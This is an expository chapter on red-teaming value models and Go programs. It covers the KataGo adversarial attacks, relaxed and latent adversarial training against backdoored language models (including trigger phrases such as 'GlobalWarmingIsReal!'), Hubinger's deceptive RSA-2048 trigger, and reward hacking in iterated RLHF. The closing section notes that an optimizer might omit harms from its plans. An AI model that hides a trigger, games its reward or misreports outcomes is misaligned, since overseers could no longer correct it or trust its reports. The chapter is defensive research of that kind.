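### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

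A Go program is a more active target than a value model because it plays to win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo combines a neural network with a search through continuations, and with enough search it plays far better than any human.

The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

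Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

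Repeating the search against the patched program revealed a different weakness. The new adversary led KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. It used about 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on powerful consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of the time.

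This adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs and is much weaker than KataGo by any ordinary standard. But it learned how KataGo goes wrong, so a searcher's general ability can be a misleading measure of what it will find.

In most of the games it lost, KataGo predicted a win with over 99% confidence until late in the game, and it often changed its estimate only one move before losing the ring. This is an unknown unknown, a confident error that nobody had thought to check for. People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting it.

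People could understand the attack once they saw it. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win. Strong players judging scenarios for a value model could have labelled these positions correctly, but only if someone or something had shown them the positions.

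### What repeated patching achieves

When a search finds an error, developers can add it to the training data and search again. Bukharin and colleagues added around 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new value model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack procedure no longer succeeded.

That result applies to the same procedure, with the same kind of adversary and the same way of recognizing errors, so it does not show that another search would fail. But the researchers also trained language models with the new value models, which is a partly independent test. Training kept improving the language model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary value model before reward hacking set in. The best quality reached in the artificial setting was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was more stable training.

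The gain required about three times the computing time of ordinary training from human feedback. Performance was best with around 1,000 adversarial examples and got worse with more, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The score on a standard test of value models barely changed, at 84.0 compared with 83.3 for ordinary training, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have had little evidence that one model was much harder to exploit.

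Patching has a longer history in Go. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that searched just 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

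Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. They examined later versions of KataGo that had trained on more attack positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. Finally, they trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original architecture was to blame.

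| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
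| Vision transformer | An adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence shows that testing against familiar attacks can be misleading. The final program lost to the separately trained adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions and used less than 5% of the compute that the program had needed. With enough search, the same program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, usually losing only a few percent of games, so a developer who tested it only against those adversaries could have concluded that it was safe.

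The patches did make attacks harder. When the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, that same adversary won only 4% of games, and further training did not help it. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the unpatched KataGo at that level of search. Tseng and colleagues therefore describe the protection as partial.

Most of the new attacks still used a ring, with changes to its size, its position or the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against the variants about equally easily. KataGo did not generalize in the same way. A new training example prevents related failures only if the model learns what they have in common. The hospital's value model could likewise learn to reject deletions and still approve the "deferred" list.

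Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that it may be possible to secure a Go program fully by training it on a large and varied enough collection of attacks. The scenario generator is the bottleneck, so faster searches could help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent plays badly and doesn't need to train an adversary to find them.

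Similar results appear outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. After the researchers retrained the network on attacks that had worked, successful attacks on its main weak point fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes. *Position* (2025) describes the same cycle across research on adversarial defences, where a defence typically works against one kind of attack and then fails against another.

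A failed search is most informative when it differs from earlier searches. To test a patched value model, a developer could start the adversary from a different language model, give it more compute, or replace the second value model. If several of these new searches fail, or succeed only with rapidly increasing effort, that is better evidence than another failure by the old adversary.

### Paying people to find confident errors

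KataGo's users had little reason to look for ways to break it. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to look for errors in two programs that checked web pages on behalf of advertisers, one for hate speech and the other for adult content.

Inspecting random pages is inefficient because hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. If a detection program misses one hateful page in twenty, an inspector has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed. Developers can save effort by inspecting the pages about which the program is least certain, but they are then less likely to find the errors it makes confidently.

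The participants were ordinary online workers who received a very small payment for submitting pages and up to 50 cents for each one the program got wrong. The reward grew with the program's confidence in its wrong answer. Trusted judges checked the submissions.

The researchers needed several attempts to make this work. At first, participants waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers showed them the program's classification immediately. Participants then submitted harmless pages that the program had flagged as hateful, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some sent in random pages and claimed that the program was wrong. The payment scheme had encouraged a form of reward hacking, so the researchers split the two kinds of error into separate tasks and rejected submissions that did not fit.

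In the final version, the program misclassified 27% of the pages that participants submitted for hate speech, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across its confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In about a quarter of the errors that participants found, the program was fully confident that an offensive page was harmless.

These errors also shared patterns. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on the pages that had beaten the program, and it predicted the correct labels of other such pages fairly well. It did poorly on errors from the ordinary sample, and a classifier trained on the ordinary errors did poorly on the participants' pages. The two methods were finding different problems, so each could find errors that the other missed.

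The hospital could give its staff a similar task. People asked for good plans think about clinics and operating theatres, but if they are asked for a plan that would score above 9 and harm patients, they think about the length of the list, especially if they can see the score at once and try again. A receptionist might take only minutes to think of deleting patients from the list, despite knowing much less about hospital planning than the optimizer.

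This approach works only if people can recognize the harm. Attenberg and colleagues assumed that anyone who looked at a page would agree on its correct label. But a hospital plan's consequences may take months to appear, and staff could disagree about whether the benefits justify them. Participants can also submit only what they can find or write, so most of them would probably miss a failure that requires rare specialist knowledge.

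### Why some targets are easier to search

Weak searchers don't always succeed. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a system, in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. Across more than 600 pairs of models, they found that red-teaming became much less successful once the target was more capable than the searcher.

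This seems to conflict with an 8-billion-parameter adversary fooling a 340-billion-parameter value model. The likely explanation is that the two kinds of target respond to attacks differently. A capable language model may recognize a harmful request and refuse it, and greater ability can make it better at this. A value model has to score whatever it receives, so a searcher can submit thousands of slightly different options and use the scores to improve them, while the value model stays the same.

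KataGo falls between these cases. It chooses each move to try to win, but the adversary could train against a fixed copy for as long as its budget allowed. When KataGo searched further ahead during a game, the attacks became less reliable because the extra search revealed some dangers that its network had misjudged. A plain value model has no equivalent way to check its initial score. A developer could let it reason for longer or look up facts before scoring, but each score would then take more computation, and the Go results suggest that this would reduce the errors without eliminating them.

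The same openness helps the optimizer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that the risk to a helper model depends on whether the main system has an incentive to exploit it, what resources the system has to do so, and how much it can find out about the helper. Training against a learned value model creates a strong incentive, because exploiting the model's mistakes raises the system's reward. A model that developers use only for a final check is less exposed, since the system cannot learn from its verdicts by trial and error.

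Updating the value model with new human judgements during training can reduce the danger, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that the main system may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or may learn to deceive people instead.

A developer's main advantage is that it can search first. The adversary can also concentrate on errors, while the optimizer may spend much of its effort on options that really are good. But both search the same value model, and the optimizer may be able to write options that the adversary could not write with any number of queries. At the hospital, these could include plans that use the rule about unanswered letters.

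## Failures a weaker searcher cannot construct

The adversaries that beat KataGo and large value models had to produce the moves or answers that exposed the weakness. Sometimes a searcher cannot produce the input that would reveal a failure, even if it has an exact description of the failure.

### A trigger that nobody can produce

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated such a failure with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge that is the product of two unpublished primes. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can check a proposed pair by multiplying, but finding the pair would take far more computing power than the developers have. An adversary could understand this rule completely and still be unable to write an input that triggers it. If someone published the factors years later, the deployed model would start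 to misbehave.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) uses the example to describe a deceptive model, which behaves well during training and looks for signs that training is over. The factors make a good sign because developers cannot fake them. Any condition that is easier to check than to produce could also work. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, would be even harder for the adversary to deal with, because it could not be sure that a valid trigger exists.

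The example proves that searching through concrete cases cannot, in general, find every failure, however well the searcher understands the model. It doesn't show how common such failures are. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that checks for the factors of a particular number, and Hubinger's version assumes a model that is trying to avoid detection.

Researchers can study a milder version by planting triggers. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 language models, each trained to give a particular response to a trigger, on 1,000 prompts without the trigger. Fifty-nine of the models never gave the planted response, and none gave it more than five times. A tester could have typed the trigger, but one who didn't know it would have seen little or no sign of a problem.

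Hubinger gives a formula for how much reassurance such tests provide. If a model passes n tests, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is

m / (m + n + 1)

After 1,000 successful tests, the formula gives about a 1% chance of at least one failure in the next ten uses and a 50% chance in the next 1,000. Like the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, it applies only if the tests and later uses come from the same source, so it does not cover failures caused by a trigger that cannot appear during testing.

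### Options that the searcher cannot invent

A value model can fail in a similar way without being deceptive if it overrates an option that the searcher cannot devise. Suppose the hospital's optimizer invents a drug that neither the staff nor the weaker AI models could have designed. The drug removes patients' symptoms while their disease gets worse. The patients feel well, 9,500 of them leave the waiting list, and the plan scores 9.5.

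Whether the adversaries could still have found the error depends on what the value model scores. If it scores short forecasts, an adversary can write that a new drug removes symptoms and that 9,500 patients leave the list, without knowing how to make the drug. The value model gives this forecast 9.5 points, but a doctor who reviews it may ask what happens to the disease.

But suppose the hospital requires a complete plan, including the drug's chemical structure, and runs it through a simulator of the human body. A made-up molecule would have no effect in the simulation, so the list would stay long and the score low. Only the real design would expose the error, just as only the real factors would trigger Christiano's model.

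Developers can therefore make some of these failures easier to find by having the value model judge outcomes instead of methods. Like hindsight simulation, this approach depends on a forecast that includes the harm.

The problem is hard to avoid altogether. Checking something is often easier than producing it, which is why value models are useful and why the RSA-2048 example works. A value model can score a plan in seconds even if an optimizer needed months to find it, so a weaker searcher will be unable to produce some of the plans the value model can score. How many of those scores are badly wrong depends on how well the value model generalizes.

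### Describing a class of inputs

In response, Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe an input rather than write one. For example, it can propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", even though nobody can write such an input. Christiano calls this kind of description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description.

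Hubinger turns this judgement into a penalty for training. The adversary proposes a description α, and the overseer estimates two probabilities:

penalty = P(input fits α) × P(model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits α)

Both probabilities refer to the inputs the model will receive in deployment. Training changes the model to reduce the penalty, and the adversary looks for another description.

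For the hospital, "behaves unacceptably" could mean giving a high score to a plan that people would reject if they understood its results. Suppose the adversary proposes "plans that shorten the list while patients get sicker". If the overseer thinks the optimizer will choose such a plan 20% of the time, and that the value model will overrate 90% of them, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. This is the probability that the optimizer chooses a plan that fits the description and the value model overrates it. If the overseer's estimates are right, the penalty cannot exceed the total probability of failure, but it can be lower because the value model may also overrate other kinds of plan.

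Hubinger defines unacceptable behaviour more narrowly, so that honest mistakes and failures to do anything useful do not count. That definition would not protect a value model, because an optimizer can exploit an honest mistake as easily as a deliberate one. The hospital would need a stricter standard for its value model, and that standard would be harder to meet.

In Christiano's original version, the overseer answers yes or no. Christiano requires that a model be able to behave acceptably on every allowed description without too much difficulty, and that the adversary be able to find a description that exposes a bad model. The first requirement rules out descriptions that already contain the failure, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass. This restriction matters less in Hubinger's version, which uses probabilities. Such inputs would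 be extremely unlikely for a good model, so the description would add almost nothing to the penalty.

However, the adversary could then propose "any input on which the model fails". That description would be correct but would leave all the work to the overseer. Hubinger sees two possible benefits in keeping a separate adversary. Developers can restrict it to descriptions that are easier to check and train it directly to find descriptions with a high penalty.

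### Why the overseer needs to look inside

The overseer has to know how likely an input is before deciding how much it matters. At the hospital, that likelihood depends on the optimizer. The planning assistant rarely writes the removal plan, but a strong search would almost always choose it. An overseer who estimated the likelihood from how often the assistant writes the plan would make the penalty far too small. Each correction to the value model also changes which plan scores highest, so the overseer would have to keep updating the estimate.

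The probability of failure is harder to estimate. Nobody can produce matching inputs to run the model on, so the overseer has to work out its likely behaviour from its internal computations. Hubinger lists several things that would help to understand, including the model's knowledge of the world, the factors that most affect its decisions, and any goal that guides an internal search.

At the hospital, inspectors might discover that the score depends on the length of the list and ignores patients' health. They could then conclude that the value model would overrate any plan that shortens the list without improving patients' health. That would cover the drug, even if the inspectors didn't have it and had never thought of it. The same discovery would explain the removal plan and the "deferred" list. This is a major advantage over testing plans one at a time, but it works only if the inspectors'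 explanation of the score also holds for unfamiliar plans.

Hubinger argues that the overseer can ignore conditions that the model cannot detect, because they would not affect its behaviour. This works less well for value models. Suppose a plan uses a drug that causes harm only after ten years, and the value model cannot detect this. The plan's score is then wrong because it does not reflect the harm. The overseer therefore has to understand both the value model and the plan's real effects.

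Relaxed adversarial training could also fail even if the overseer's estimates are reliable. Every bad model must have some description that would convince the overseer of the danger, and the adversary must be able to find it. Hubinger thinks the overseer can make this easier by staying uncertain until the model's internals give good reason for confidence.

But the same caution makes it harder to approve a good model. Hubinger's most critical requirement is that developers can find a capable model whose good behaviour the overseer can verify. A value model might score every plan correctly and still not meet this requirement, because nobody understands how it does so. Hubinger also proposes that the overseer consult a copy of the model, which helps with the model's specialist knowledge, but the copy may not be trustworthy.

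### Changing the model's internal state

Latent adversarial training avoids some of these demands by letting the adversary alter the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to each other. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, calls this adversary the Surgeon. In the RSA-2048 example, if some part of the model switches on when it detects the factors, the Surgeon can switch that part on directly, without factoring anything. Training can then teach the model to behave well even when that part is on.

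The Surgeon needs limits because it could otherwise make any model fail by rewriting the last layer. Jermyn suggests keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. If the limits are too loose, the model always fails and training makes no progress, but if they are too tight, the Surgeon may miss the dangerous state. Jermyn also warns that the method would fail if the model's computations were effectively encrypted or if the model had already become robustly deceptive, so developers would have to use the method from the start.

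Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested a version that needs no description of the failure. Its objective is

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the earlier part of the network, g is the later part, and θ contains the parameters of both. For each input x with correct output y, the adversary chooses the change δ, of size at most ε, that causes the largest error L. Training then adjusts θ to reduce that error. Some of the altered states could not result from any real input. This is useful because the adversary doesn't have to find a real input, but training may end up reducing errors on states that will never occur.

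Casper and colleagues first trained networks to respond wrongly to hidden triggers, then tried to remove those responses without using the triggers. For an image classifier, they measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to failures. Latent adversarial training improved this trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for triggers that were small patches and for types of attack not included in training. For triggers made of natural image features, it improved the trade-off only 1.5% more.

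The second task, in which a classifier had to recognize text that described people being injured, was closer to a value model's work. The advantage on this task was only about 1%. In some language-model experiments, both kinds of adversarial training made a model more sensitive to its hidden trigger. Developers who did not know the trigger could not have measured this harm directly.

Results were stronger when researchers told the adversary what kind of bad behaviour to look for. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used five language models that gave harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. During training, which did not require the secret phrases, the adversary changed activations to make harmful answers more likely, and the model learned to prefer harmless ones anyway.

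A separate value model then scored the answers for safety. With the phrase "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", one model's average score was −10.1 before training, −4.3 after ordinary preference training, and 2.5 after latent adversarial training. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0. The method improved every model considerably, with little or no apparent loss of quality on prompts without the phrase.

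These experiments show that developers can suppress a hidden response without finding its trigger. But Sheshadri and colleagues had to know roughly what the response was, and their results depended on which layers they changed and by how much. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none had learned to hide the response from this kind of intervention.

Later work has tried to broaden the method or reduce the compute it needs. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains models with random changes to their activations, which avoids the search for harmful ones. In the image experiments of Casper and colleagues, however, random changes gave a worse trade-off than adversarial ones. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better balance between robustness and compute.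 *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses general statements about personality. The adversary pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches the model to resist. If the effect carries over from statements to actions, developers may not have to list every harmful action.

Other researchers are looking for internal signs that a hidden trigger exists. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examines whether models with different triggers and harmful responses share an internal mechanism. If so, developers could learn to recognize it by planting triggers themselves. An accidental error in a value model might leave no such sign, because nobody trained the model to respond to a special input.

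The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes close to producing the descriptions that relaxed adversarial training needs. One test model repeated a hateful sentence whenever a prompt began with a particular deployment tag. The method's top result for this model was a group of phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them triggered the behaviour, but together they suggested that the trigger was related to deployment. For another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to roleplay as an archaic character. Someone who only ran these prompts would have seen nothing wrong, so an investigator has to treat the pattern in the prompts as a warning.

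Applying latent adversarial training to a value model raises a further problem, because some changes to the model's internal state should change its score. A chatbot should refuse a request for bomb instructions however the adversary changes its internal state. But if a change makes a value model represent a hospital plan as leaving patients sicker, the score should fall. Training the model to keep the original score could teach it to ignore the information that people care about. A developer would have to separate changes that represent a different outcome from changes that only distort the score, which again requires some understanding of the model's internals.

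### Judging descriptions instead of plans

Scenario generators can use the same idea without looking inside a model. The hospital could ask people to judge a general description, such as "patients are removed from the list by any means", as well as complete plans. Doctors can reject this description without knowing about the regional rule on unanswered letters. The value model could then learn from the description and apply the judgement to plans nobody has written yet.

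How well this works depends partly on how general the description is:

| Description | Bad plans it covers | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who do not answer a letter are deleted | The removal plan | Misses the "deferred" list |
| Patients are removed from the list by any means | The removal plan, the "deferred" list and unknown methods of removal | Also rejects closing the records of people who moved away |
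| Hospital figures improve while patients get sicker | All of these, plus the symptom drug | Requires a reliable forecast of patients' health |

The last description works even for the drug, because people can condemn the result without understanding the chemistry. A description that said "patients leave the list in a way that people would reject" would cover even more plans, but it would teach the value model nothing about how to recognize them.

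People may also judge a broad description by imagining typical examples. If the hospital asks about "patients leave the list without an operation", a doctor might think of people who recovered through physiotherapy and approve. But the optimizer searches for the plan with the highest score, which could be the removal plan. Judges therefore need to consider the worst plans that fit a description, or split it into narrower descriptions until their answer no longer depends on the details. Splitting makes each judgement more reliable, but it again requires someone to anticipate particular kinds of plan.

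The value model also has to recognize that a new plan fits the description, even if the plan presents the removals as record cleanup. A strong optimizer will tend to find wording or methods that the value model misclassifies. Lecture notes from MIT describe a similar difficulty with image classifiers. Researchers would like to count an attack as fair only if the altered image still shows the same class of object, but people's idea of "the same object" is hard to turn into a precise rule.

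A new option can also fall outside the concepts people used in the description. Suppose the optimizer invents a treatment that leaves patients ill but makes them sincerely content with their illness, so they ask to leave the list. Nobody removed them against their will, and their disease is no worse. Doctors might disagree about whether the treatment helped the patients or took something important from them, and their earlier judgement about removing patients by any means does not settle the question.

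Mechanical ventilators created a similar problem in medicine. Before them, people could agree that surgeons should take vital organs only from the dead, without deciding whether someone was dead if their brain had permanently stopped working but their heart was still beating. Ventilators made such cases possible, so doctors and lawmakers had to decide. A value model trained on the earlier agreement could have learned it perfectly and still had no human judgement to apply to those patients.

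## Using the system itself to propose scenarios

If only the optimizer can find the options that a value model rates highest, developers can let it find them, show them to people before it acts, and correct the value model when people object. People can make these judgements once the options exist, just as they could discuss the cases of ventilated patients once ventilators were in use. The hospital's optimizer would write the removal plan, doctors would reject it, and no patient would lose a place on the list. Researchers call such scenarios on-policy because they come from the current behaviour of the system in training.

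### From a capability gap to a lag of one round

The proposal is a loop:

1. Train the system to score highly on the current value model.
2. Draw a sample of the options that it now produces.
3. Ask people to compare them.
4. Refit the value model with the new comparisons.
5. Return to step 1.

By the tenth round, the value model has learned from options that the system wrote after the ninth. The capability gap now depends on how much the system has changed in the one round since then, and no longer on the limits of the assistant that wrote the hospital's first 1,000 plans.

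A lag of one round can still be dangerous if the system changes a lot during that round. Developers can limit the change by measuring the drift penalty from the previous round's system instead of the original one. The earlier limit of exp(R/β) on how much more likely an option can become then applies to each round. With R = 10 and β = 4.3, the limit is about tenfold. Suppose the removal plan starts at one proposal in 10,000 and spreads at this rate, while people judge 1,000 proposals in each round.

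| Round | Share of proposals that are removal plans | Chance that the judges see at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 3 | 1% | Over 99.9% |

The judges almost certainly see the plan by the third round, when it is still only one proposal in 100. With a much weaker penalty, they could have only a 10% chance of seeing the plan before a single round of training turns it from a rare proposal into the usual one.

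The loop also gives the value model a stronger training signal from the plans people reject, because the more the optimizer exploits an error, the more often that error appears in the next round's data. When one of the hospital's 1,000 plans was a removal plan, getting all its comparisons wrong added only about 0.01 to the average loss. If ten are removal plans, the same mistake affects about 100 of the 5,000 comparisons and adds about 0.11.

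A simpler version suits a single large decision. The hospital could search through 60,000 plans and show doctors only the highest-scoring one. If the doctors reject that plan, the hospital would refit the value model and search again, repeating this until they approve one. The value model does not have to be right about every plan, as long as the doctors are right about the one they approve. How long this takes depends on how well the value model generalizes from each rejection.

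### Fixed and updated value models in games

The loop predates today's language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran its parts at the same time. An agent practised a task, trying to maximize its predicted reward, while people compared pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The value model learned from all the comparisons so far. The first clips came from an untrained agent, and later clips showed whatever it had learned by then. In one case, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without a hand-written reward or a demonstration.

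The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using a program that knew the true score as the judge, and the agents did poorly. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same events. The researchers explain that the agent's situation changes as it learns, so a value model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. The judge made no mistakes, so the failure came from the scenarios missing from those clips.

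Ibarz, Leike and colleagues later trained agents on nine Atari games while updating the value model with new comparisons (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). They then froze the value model from each game's most successful run and trained a new agent from scratch against it. This gave a fixed value model a better chance, because it had already learned from up to 6,800 comparisons spread over an earlier agent's training. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found loopholes that greatly raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed.

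When the researchers kept updating the value model, new comparisons could correct such behaviour once it made up a significant part of the agent's actions. Performance sometimes dropped temporarily, especially when the labels contained errors, but the researchers found lasting reward hacking only with frozen value models.

The frozen models failed even though they had been through the whole loop with another agent. A new agent explores in a different order and can reach options that the earlier agent never tried. So a developer who uses one system's value model to train a more capable system reopens the capability gap, even if people judged the first system's behaviour in every round.

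The experiments also show that a system cannot propose scenarios that its own behaviour never reaches. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress, because these games require long sequences of correct moves that an agent is very unlikely to find by chance. With demonstrations by human experts, agents began to make progress. Similarly, in ReQueST's navigation task, the baseline that used the agent's own behaviour never showed anyone the trap. Scenarios from people or other models are therefore still useful, particularly early in training and for situations that will arise only in deployment.

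### Repeated rounds with language models

Developers of language models usually run the loop in separate rounds, called iterated RLHF. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) examined how much iterated RLHF reduces reward hacking. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model against 70-million-parameter value models, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Each of the four rounds used new answers to 1,000 instructions, and they repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds.

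After one round, the true reward fell below zero once the system's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200. After four rounds, the true reward stayed positive even at such distances, provided each round restarted from the original system. The value model's scores also came closer to the judge's. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth in every version of the loop.

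The researchers got the best results by training the value model on the comparisons from all rounds. Using only the newest comparisons did worse, as did drawing a sample from all rounds to keep the amount of data constant. The larger amount of data probably explains much of this, but old comparisons also contain information that new ones may lack. Suppose the hospital's optimizer stops proposing removal plans after doctors reject them. A fresh value model trained only on the newest proposals might never learn that removal plans are bad.

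Continuing to train the previous round's system was riskier. The system overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimization had made its answers less varied, so later training had fewer distinct answers to learn from. Blending the system's parameters with those of an earlier version helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Correcting a value model therefore does not automatically correct a system that has already learned to exploit it.

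Restarting from the original system avoids this problem but limits how far training can go. It also weakens the argument that the judges are only one round behind. A restarted system may find a different way to get a high score, as the new agents did in the Atari games. The comparisons from earlier rounds help only if the new way resembles the earlier ones.

These experiments are good evidence that fresh, correct judgements reduce reward hacking, but they used very small models and an artificial judge that was right by definition. They did not test proposals that the judge could not understand, which is the harder case for a stronger optimizer.

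### Updating the value model without new judgements

Human comparisons take time and money, so several recent methods update the value model without them. These methods can make the model more accurate in the range where the system now operates, but they add no information about what people think of a new kind of option.

One method gives old comparisons new weights. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the observation that a value model may be too simple to match human judgement everywhere. It then fits best where it has the most data, which is where the original system wrote its answers. As the system changes, their method refits the value model and gives each old comparison the weight

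w = [ π_now(y_chosen) / π_ref(y_chosen) ] × [ π_now(y_rejected) / π_ref(y_rejected) ]

where π_now is the current system and π_ref is the original one that wrote both answers. A comparison counts for more if the current system is more likely to write the two answers. In a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method raised the average win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, according to a larger reward model acting as the judge.

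The method also changes the drift penalty to measure drift from the previous stage's system, which lets training go further. A separate comparison, with one run of each version, measured the effect of this change.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| Ordinary training with a new reference point | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

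The new reference point alone produced about two-thirds of the full improvement. The weights also differed very little from one another in the language experiments. Widely varying weights make the fit unstable, so the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which shrinks even a millionfold difference to about 1.4%.

Weighting requires the original system to have some chance of writing every answer that the current one writes. Language models formally meet this condition, but weights can only adjust existing comparisons. None of the hospital's 1,000 plans separates a short list from healthy patients, so no choice of weights, however strong, would correct the score.

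Other methods create new comparisons from the models' own answers. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains the value model to prefer the newly trained system's answer to the previous version's, which assumes that training has made the system better. An 8-billion-parameter chat model trained this way raised its win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions with GPT-4 as the judge. A comparable method that did not update the value model reached 47.2%.

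The assumption fails exactly when the system has begun to hack the reward. The hospital's old system proposed weekend clinics and the new one proposes removing patients, so the method would train the value model to score removing patients higher. Shi and colleagues filter out comparisons that look wrong and select the best version of the system from each round, but both safeguards rely on the previous value model's scores. That model gives the removal plan 9.5 points and the clinics 4, so the false comparison would pass the filter.

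*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that lets the value model use the system's internal activations as well as its answers. After each training step, the value model learns from the answers it scored highest and lowest for the same request, and part of the loss pushes the scores further apart. The researchers report gains of 5.2% to 8.0% in the AlpacaEval 2 win rate over ordinary training, with little extra computation.

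The activations could contain useful information about a plan. For instance, if the hospital's optimizer represents that the removed patients will get sicker, the value model could in principle detect this. But the value model would still have to learn that people object to that outcome. R2M takes its labels from the value model's own ranking, which puts the removal plan first, so the update would reinforce the mistake.

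This helps explain how a system and its value model can adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them, as Wang and colleagues warn in their survey. Labels from a separate AI judge are a middle case, because the judge may have learned something about people's values from other data, but the value model also inherits the judge's blind spots. Good benchmark results do not rule out such blind spots, because most benchmark questions resemble cases where the models already agree with people.

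### Plans on paper and critics of equal ability

The optimizer can describe a plan and the consequences it predicts, and people can judge the description without carrying out the plan. This helps with the symptom drug, which nobody weaker than the optimizer could design. The optimizer can supply the design, so the value model and the judges can evaluate it before any patient takes the drug.

However, the judges now depend on the optimizer's account. If the optimizer forecasts that 9,500 patients will feel well and leave the list, but doesn't mention the disease, doctors may approve. The omission could be deliberate, but it could also be a result of training, because a system trained to write plans that score well will tend to learn which details lower the score.

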